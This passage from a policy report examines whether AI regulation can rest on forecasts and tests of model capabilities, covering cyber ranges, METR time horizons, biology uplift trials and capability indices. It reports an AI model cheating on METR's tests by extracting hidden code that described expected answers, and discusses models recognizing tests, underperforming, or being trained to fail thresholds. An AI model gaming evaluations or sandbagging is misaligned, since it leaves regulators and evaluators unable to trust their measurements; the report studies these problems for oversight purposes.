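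Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. That year, Wei and colleagues identified "emergent" abilities, which larger models had but small models almost entirely lacked, so they could not be predicted from the small models' results. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Scoring only completely correct answers can show a jump where giving partial credit shows steady progress, as in the table.

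Ruan and colleagues added that earlier studies had used too few models. With only five models spread over a huge range of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump. They predicted where models would start to succeed on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They based these predictions mostly on models that did little better than chance.

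Better metrics and more data have not removed every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" whatever the metric. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) cite 2024 work by Schaeffer and other co-authors as evidence that noisy metrics and differences in training often disrupt the trends.

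A sudden jump in a model's score can matter to a regulator even if it results entirely from how the test is scored. The victim of a cyberattack suffers most of the damage when the whole attack succeeds, so an all-or-nothing score tracks harm more closely than one that gives partial credit. Partial credit can give an earlier warning, but only if someone has already identified the steps the attack requires and has been testing models on them.

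### How accurate forecasts have been

A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on individual tasks. Owen found this in 2024 by relating training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores on six benchmarks. Two predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, either the first number from Ruan's method or an Elo rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers. To test the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two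 and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Measure of general ability | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First number from Ruan's method | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used release date and no information about compute. Release date probably did well because frontier developers improve their methods and increase their compute at the same time, and the date reflects both. But a forecast based on the date describes the best model likely to exist by then, so it can't distinguish between two training plans submitted on the same day, which a regulator would need to do. The test also covered a short period, only two months for some groups, and few of the models were at the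 frontier.

The researchers then used release date and Elo ratings to forecast how agents would perform in January 2026. They predicted that agents would fix 54% of the software bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup, or 87% with the best available tools and prompts. The 33-point gap is several times the typical error in their tests, so a forecast is of little use unless it specifies how much effort will go into the model's tools and prompts.

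Forecasts of when agents would reach a given level were even less certain. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the central estimate for a 90% score with strong elicitation was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029. The interval for matching human experts at AI research engineering ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress could be faster than they forecast, because most of their data predated reasoning models.

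Zhang and colleagues asked what score a developer could reach with a given amount of compute if it post-trained the model well. Using about 7,000 models, they estimated a ceiling for each amount of compute that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, they estimate it rose from 3% to 94% between the beginning and end of their data.

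This is modestly encouraging for rules based on compute. Zhang and colleagues tested new models only within the range of compute they had already observed, so they didn't test predictions for larger training runs. Their ceiling had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for one that ignored compute. Their ceiling also leaves out the top 2% of models, the ones a regulator would worry about most.

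Forecasts made during training might be more useful. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that replaces loss with signals based on records of how experts complete a task. The paper reports that the method predicted scores across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of other methods. A developer could make such a forecast from an early checkpoint.

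AI models themselves are not yet good at this kind of forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict how a training run would end from its results so far. Across the data sources, none did better than a forecast that the latest value would stay the same. When progress had stalled, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still predicted an improvement more than 80% of the time.

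### Which predictions a law could use

The evidence supports forecasting the average score of a developer's next model across many benchmarks, with a stated margin of error. Suppose a law required outside testing of any model likely to average more than 80%, and a developer forecast 70% for its next one. If its past forecasts had a typical error of 8 points, the 95% range would run from about 54% to 86%, and the model would have roughly an 11% chance of exceeding 80%. The law could require the developer to arrange testing whenever the top of the range was above 80%.

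Forecasting errors would be tolerable under such a rule. If the forecast were too high, the developer would pay for an unnecessary test. If it were too low, the regulator could still test the finished model, but with less time to prepare. Developers would have a reason to forecast low, so the regulator would need to compare each forecast with the eventual score and widen the range for developers that had repeatedly underestimated their models. It would also need a wider range for models trained with new methods or much more compute, because past errors would be a poor guide to how far off those forecasts might be.

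A law could not safely rely on a forecast that a model will lack a particular dangerous capability. Performance on individual tasks is much harder to predict than average performance, and success on a long task can rise quickly after a small improvement at each step. If no model yet has an ability, every past score may be close to zero, leaving forecasters no trend to extend. A government that wants to prohibit such an ability would have to test models during and after training, or keep training well below the level at which the ability might appear.

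MIRI's compute cap takes the second approach, but it still relies on a prediction that 10^24 FLOP would be too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when its draft treaty took effect. MIRI acknowledges that this is a gamble. To reduce the risk, Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, which people had already used without catastrophe. That experience is better evidence than a forecast about a much larger model, but it applies only to the methods of the time, so the draft treaty also restricts research into better methods.

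## How well can dangerous capabilities be measured after training?

Tests on a finished model can show that it has a dangerous ability, but they can rarely show that it lacks one. Taking over a simulated network shows that a model can do so under those conditions, but a model that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. A regulator enforcing a capability-based limit would need to know what each kind of test leaves out and how far a score could be from the model's actual ability.

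### Questions, simulated tasks and human trials

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers, which software can mark. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that current biology benchmarks cover factual knowledge and short computer tasks, but not manual skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, or projects that last for weeks. Experts also write many of the questions in technical language that a novice might not know how to use.

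Testers can instead give a model tools and a goal and let it act on its own. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to attack a whole simulated network, which can take dozens of steps. These tests come closer to a real attack, but they often leave out the people who would notice it and respond. The software tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have similar gaps. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledges that software scores every task, that no task involves other agents and that very few punish mistakes.

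A trial with human participants measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a task. Such trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and developers may release better models before the results appear. The volunteers may also be less skilled or less determined than someone who has decided to build a weapon.

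### Why a failed test proves little

A tester's choices can decide whether a model passes a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets models process at most 2.5 million tokens per task in one of its cybersecurity test sets, to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time but was less reliable on the sixth, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time.

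A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. AISI uses a simple scaffold in these tests and acknowledges that a stronger one would raise the scores. A human expert steering the model might raise them further. Testers need a copy of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal to help with an attack can look like an inability to carry it out.

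Even a thorough test goes out of date when the developer changes the model. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within about a month, and the newer one solved a simulated network that the older one had failed to solve. After release, customers can add better tools, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. Models may also recognize tests or underperform on them.

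A model's failure on a test therefore shows only that this version did not complete this task with these tools and this budget. A law that treated such a failure as proof of safety would reward careless testing unless it also set a minimum level of effort.

### A laboratory trial with novices

From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks without a teacher. The tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a gene therapy virus instead of a dangerous one. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety filters. The staff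 who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference chance could easily explain. The group with models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others). They also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

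So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

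If a law prohibited models that double a novice's chance of success, this trial could not show whether the models it tested were prohibited. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The trial also did not measure the most these models could contribute. Two fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because more practiced users or specialized software might achieve more.

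AISI found a much larger effect with a different measure. Novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Both findings could be right, since someone can write a good plan and then fail to carry it out. But a regulator would judge the uplift modest or severe depending on which measure it used.

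### Attacks on simulated company networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

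However, The Last Ones was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

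AISI regards these results as a minimum, because a bigger budget or better tools might have produced faster or harder attacks. But the test was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off some Windows defenses that did not work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, but it thought the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks.

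Irregular, another tester, had reached a more reassuring conclusion in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Both results could be right, because Irregular and AISI used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning.

### How much ten runs can prove

The same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so a few runs give only a rough estimate of its true success rate, meaning the share of successes in a very large number of runs. The table shows which true rates are compatible with each result at 95% confidence. Where every run had the same outcome, one end of the range is fixed at 0% or 100%.

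| Successes | Compatible true success rates |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 12 of 12 | 78% to 100% |

These ranges overlap so much that the rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is, by itself, weak evidence of improvement. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, ten runs of each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

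If the limit is one takeover in ten runs, as in the earlier example, a model with a true takeover rate of 20% would have a 38% chance of passing a ten-run test. With 100 runs, its chance would be less than 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 100 runs would cost roughly $17,000, which is very little for a frontier developer. Stricter limits need more runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers would need 299 runs without a success.

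More runs don't reduce the uncertainty about other networks. A model with a low success rate per run may still be unsafe, since an attacker can try again. If one run in ten succeeds, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing how long human experts took. METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to its results, which has the form

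p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and s is how sharply success falls on longer tasks. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If s were 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of 3 hours or less.

To estimate a model's horizon, h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Estimates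 for less capable models are also imprecise. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

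| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Newer models have the same problem. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

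### Flawed and saturated benchmarks

Some flaws in tests make a model look more capable than it is. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and many AI benchmarks lack it, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). This review for the European Commission's research service covers about 100 studies of benchmark problems. In one study, a model appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was really detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

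Models can also score well because the test questions were in their training data. In 2023, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that a programming-contest website had published before 5 September 2021. It solved none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorized the earlier answers. Developers rarely give outsiders enough information to check for this. Of 30 models in a 2024 study, only 9 came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

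Benchmark designers often leave out basic statistics as well. Another study in the review found that no more than ten of 24 leading language-model benchmarks were run several times or reported statistical significance. Only four came with the code needed to reproduce the results. A regulator could avoid these problems by writing new questions, keeping them secret and requiring repeated runs, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the test.

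Even a sound benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, a problem researchers call saturation. In Irregular's simpler network-attack challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On Zero Energy, a harder test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A regulator who had only the simpler challenges would have thought the two models were almost equally able.

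AISI has the same problem with its narrower cyber tasks. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Harder tests take months to build, and Zero Energy lasted for only one round of testing. A benchmark named in law would soon need replacing, so the regulator would need a permanent budget for developing tests.

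### Who runs the tests

Outside testers can examine an unreleased model only on terms its developer accepts. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks. It worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

OpenAI had more formal control over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

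Giving evaluators longer access doesn't necessarily let the public check their findings. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most convincing, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Philanthropic foundations provide most of METR's funding, but the companies whose models it tests also give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

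AISI, a government tester, often gets access to models before release, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it has a national cybersecurity agency to help review its simulated networks. Public funding removes the financial tie to developers, though a government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed. A capability-based limit would need a tester with a legal right to access the strongest version of a model, enough time to test it, and freedom to publish its conclusions.

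### Whether rough measurements are good enough

Defenders of capability testing can reply that imperfect tests still separate models by orders of magnitude. METR estimated that GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take people about 30 seconds. The lowest plausible estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, or 600 times as long, so it is clearly the more capable model.

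AISI's cyber tests show a similar change. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. Contamination or chance might explain a few percentage points of the rise, but hardly all of it, especially since models also complete entire attacks on networks AISI built itself.

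The reply is convincing for models that are years apart, but a legal limit usually has to separate a new model from one released a few months before. GPT-5.2, the previous leader on METR's scale, had a horizon of about 6 hours, which lies inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI calculates from METR's data that horizons have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the interval covers about 16 months of progress.

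A regulator could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level it considers intolerable, as engineers do when they rate a bridge for less weight than it can probably bear. If models improve quickly, the margin would have to cover a year or more of progress, and the rule would stop some harmless models. Several developers have accepted a similar trade-off by adding precautionary safeguards when their tests could not rule out a dangerous ability.

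Such a margin is easier to choose for cyberattacks than for biology. Testers can run each model against a simulated network hundreds of times and see the average number of completed steps rise from one model to the next. In biology, the best published trial took eight weeks and could not distinguish a slight hindrance from a more than twofold improvement.

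## Should the trigger be a general capability index or a list of dangerous capabilities?

A capability-based limit can cover models that do well on a general capability index, which is a single score computed from many benchmarks, or models that show dangerous abilities in tests of listed domains, such as cyberattack and biological weapons. An index is cheaper and may catch models with dangers that nobody has thought of, but it can miss a model that is dangerous in one domain and unremarkable in the rest. The two work best in sequence, with the regulator using an index to choose which models go through the expensive domain tests.

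### How the EU proposal builds an index

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models that match the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but it leaves open how to measure this. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, suggests a method. The method relies on the finding by Ruan and colleagues that one number can summarize most of the differences between models' benchmark scores.

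The regulator, perhaps advised by an expert group, first chooses the benchmarks. Each should be widely used and publicly available, and should measure either general ability or a skill the others leave out. As a rough guide, it should cost at most $1,000 to run and take one skilled person at most three days. It must also not be saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

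They suggest six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge, GPQA Diamond consists of questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, and the hardest level of MATH tests mathematical reasoning. HumanEval tests simple programming. Small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test models as agents on software and machine-learning tasks. As an example, they ran the first four on 33 models.

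Principal components analysis then turns the scores into weights. For each benchmark, software subtracts the average score of all the models and divides by the spread of the scores, which puts every benchmark on the same scale. It then finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This sum, the first principal component, is the index:

I = Σ p_i · (x_i − m_i) / s_i

where x_i is the model's score on benchmark i, m_i and s_i are the average and the spread of scores on that benchmark, and p_i is the benchmark's weight. Once the regulator fixes m, s and p, the formula reduces to

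I = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

with each score written as a fraction of 1. Developers can put in their own scores and see where they stand.

Finally, the regulator picks a reference model it considers just capable enough to cover and uses that model's index as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an arbitrary example. Its four scores give an index of 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights.

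| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH, hardest level | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 56% | 57% | 94% | 1.78 |
| GPT-4o (the line) | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 44% | 52% | 88% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models reached the threshold. Most developers would not need to run every test, because a model that scored below 65% on the first, MMLU-Pro, would be exempt. That rule would have exempted 19 of the 33 models.

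The four weights were nearly equal, at 23% to 26% of the total each, so a plain average would rank the models similarly. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend such an average if the regulator wants the simplest reasonable method. Both methods obscure much of the models' particular strengths and weaknesses, which account for the variation between models beyond the 69% that the first component explained.

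The ranking is fairly stable. When the researchers removed any one benchmark, at least 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. But small changes in score can still move models near a legal threshold across it. Mistral Large would have crossed with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, and testers can easily disagree by more than that. Anthropic claimed 65% on this benchmark for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. A ten-point difference changes the index by 0.33, which is enough to put even GPT-4o mini over the threshold.

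Hobbhahn and colleagues present their data as a demonstration and acknowledge that it contains errors. In their results, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, beats OpenAI's o1-preview on the hardest mathematics, which is implausible.

### Safeguards against deliberate underperformance

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a legal threshold would give some of them a reason to want low ones. A developer could train a model to fail the chosen tests, or test a capable model badly. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored below much weaker models because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. That was an accident, but a developer could set a low token limit on purpose.

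Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. The regulator would prescribe how to run each test and could keep some questions hidden. If the regulator used the developer's stated method and got a substantially better result, the regulator's result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to deter cheating, since customers look at the same benchmarks. That deterrent would be weak for a model built for internal use.

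The regulator would also have to prescribe how long the model may reason. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Artificial Analysis reports that its index gives this OpenAI model a score of 43 at the lowest reasoning setting and 57 at the highest. Safeguards cause a similar problem. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks to an older model, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Evaluators had to choose between scoring the model itself and scoring the product customers get. Only a score for the model itself is suitable for a rule about dangerous abilities.

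### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To use the EU formula, a regulator needs every model's score on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues, avoids this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Educational testers use the same approach to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

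score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the scores to IQ scores, because assumptions in the statistical model determine the size of the gaps between them. A regulator could still check whether a new model scores higher than a reference model, but couldn't use a ten-point gap to say how much more dangerous one model is than another.

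The Epoch index has no maximum, so it can keep rising as testers add harder benchmarks. The EU formula has a maximum of 4.90, which a model would reach by answering everything correctly, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025.

According to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has also used this method to build an internal index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so outsiders can't readily check them. If a law relied on an index, the regulator would need to be able to recalculate it.

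### Saturation and re-estimation

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate "in months".

The benchmarks in the EU proposal are becoming outdated. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the best models and that MMLU-Pro was close to that point. They considered GPQA Diamond clearly unsaturated in February 2025, when the best of their 33 models scored 72%. By late August 2026 the best score was 94.6%, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). GPQA Diamond would still not count as saturated under the one-point rule, although little room remains and some of its listed answers may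 be wrong. The proposal lets the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases. None of the proposal's six benchmarks is among the nine in version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, according to the company's page on GPT-6 Astra.

Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want the regulator to review the benchmarks, the line and the test instructions every six months. Each review would change the formula. If the average MMLU-Pro score in the regulator's table rose by ten points, for example, every model's index, including the reference model's, would fall by 0.26, so this change alone would be harmless. Changes to the formula's weights could matter more, since they can move a model past the reference model even if neither model has changed.

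The Epoch index shifts more often. Seven newly added benchmarks fed into it in July 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that new data can slightly change a model's score even when the model's own results have not changed. A developer could therefore cross a legal threshold without doing anything. A regulator could prevent this by freezing the formula between reviews, as the EU proposal does, and judging each model by the version in force when its developer tested it.

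Freezing the formula doesn't make the estimate more precise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. If those two scores were as uncertain as Gemini's, a threshold set between them would have separated the models almost at random.

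### Lists of dangerous capabilities

A domain trigger starts from a particular harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how companies do this for cyberattacks. They identify the worst plausible outcomes, for instance by studying past attacks such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya, and then write scenarios that specify the attacker and the weakness exploited. Testers can look for the abilities such an attack would require.

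The EU's code of practice guides developers on meeting their duties under the AI Act. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, lists four risks that its third draft would have them always assess:

- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
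- loss of control over autonomous models

Company policies overlap with this list. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by the end of 2025 all set thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattack. The EU code lists automated AI research as an ability developers should examine, but not as a separate risk. Companies single it out because a model that can do the work of AI researchers could help produce much more capable models before anyone has tested them. Automated AI research could also lead to loss of control. Manipulation is harder to regulate this way because, according to Vanschoren, tests for it are at an early stage.

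General benchmarks provide little evidence about most of these dangers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU code lists. They first checked the model against human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

| Ability in the EU code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
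| Cyberattack | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Most of the questions tested factual accuracy or social bias instead. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are not enough to show that a developer has assessed its risks. Their evidence supports this only for general benchmarks, because they left out coding tests and specialized security tests. Vanschoren describes the cyber tests as quite mature, and AISI's simulated networks measure far more than 31 quiz questions could.

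The Epoch index has the same gap. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate cyber index. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* used about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning known weaknesses into working attacks. A regulator watching only the general index could have missed that advance.

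Some domain tests measure whether a model tends to do harm rather than whether it can. Vanschoren's examples include AI Luminate, which checks how well a model resists prompts for dangerous or illegal material. A model could pass by refusing to give answers it is able to produce, so regulators can't use such a test to enforce a capability-based limit.

### Two models with the same index

Suppose a regulator gives equal weight to mathematics, science, coding and network attack, and tests two invented models.

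| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Network attack | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

No threshold on this index can separate the two models. A threshold of 55 covers both, and a threshold of 65 covers neither. If only a score above 80 on network attack is dangerous, a regulator using the index has to either burden the harmless model or miss the dangerous one. A threshold of 80 on the network attack score would cover only model B, the dangerous one.

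Giving network attack more weight helps with these two models but creates a new error. If network attack counts for half the index, A scores 50 and B scores 70, so a line at 65 catches only B. But a model with 95 in the other three subjects and 35 in network attack also scores 65, so the line catches it too. In any weighted average, strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another. A list of domain triggers avoids this because regulators judge each ability separately, and one dangerous result is enough to trigger regulation.

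How much this matters depends on how often models like B appear. Abilities usually rise together, so a general-purpose model that excels at attacking networks will probably also be good at coding. But the correlation is incomplete even among today's models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four scores, roughly for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks and older question-answering tests. These predicted benchmark results that the researchers had held back much better than a single score did. However, the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and they needed extra assumptions to get a stable answer.

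A law that used an index could also weaken the correlation, because the developer of B could escape the law by making the model worse at mathematics while leaving its hacking ability intact. To escape a domain trigger, the developer would have to remove the hacking ability itself, which is what the regulator wants.

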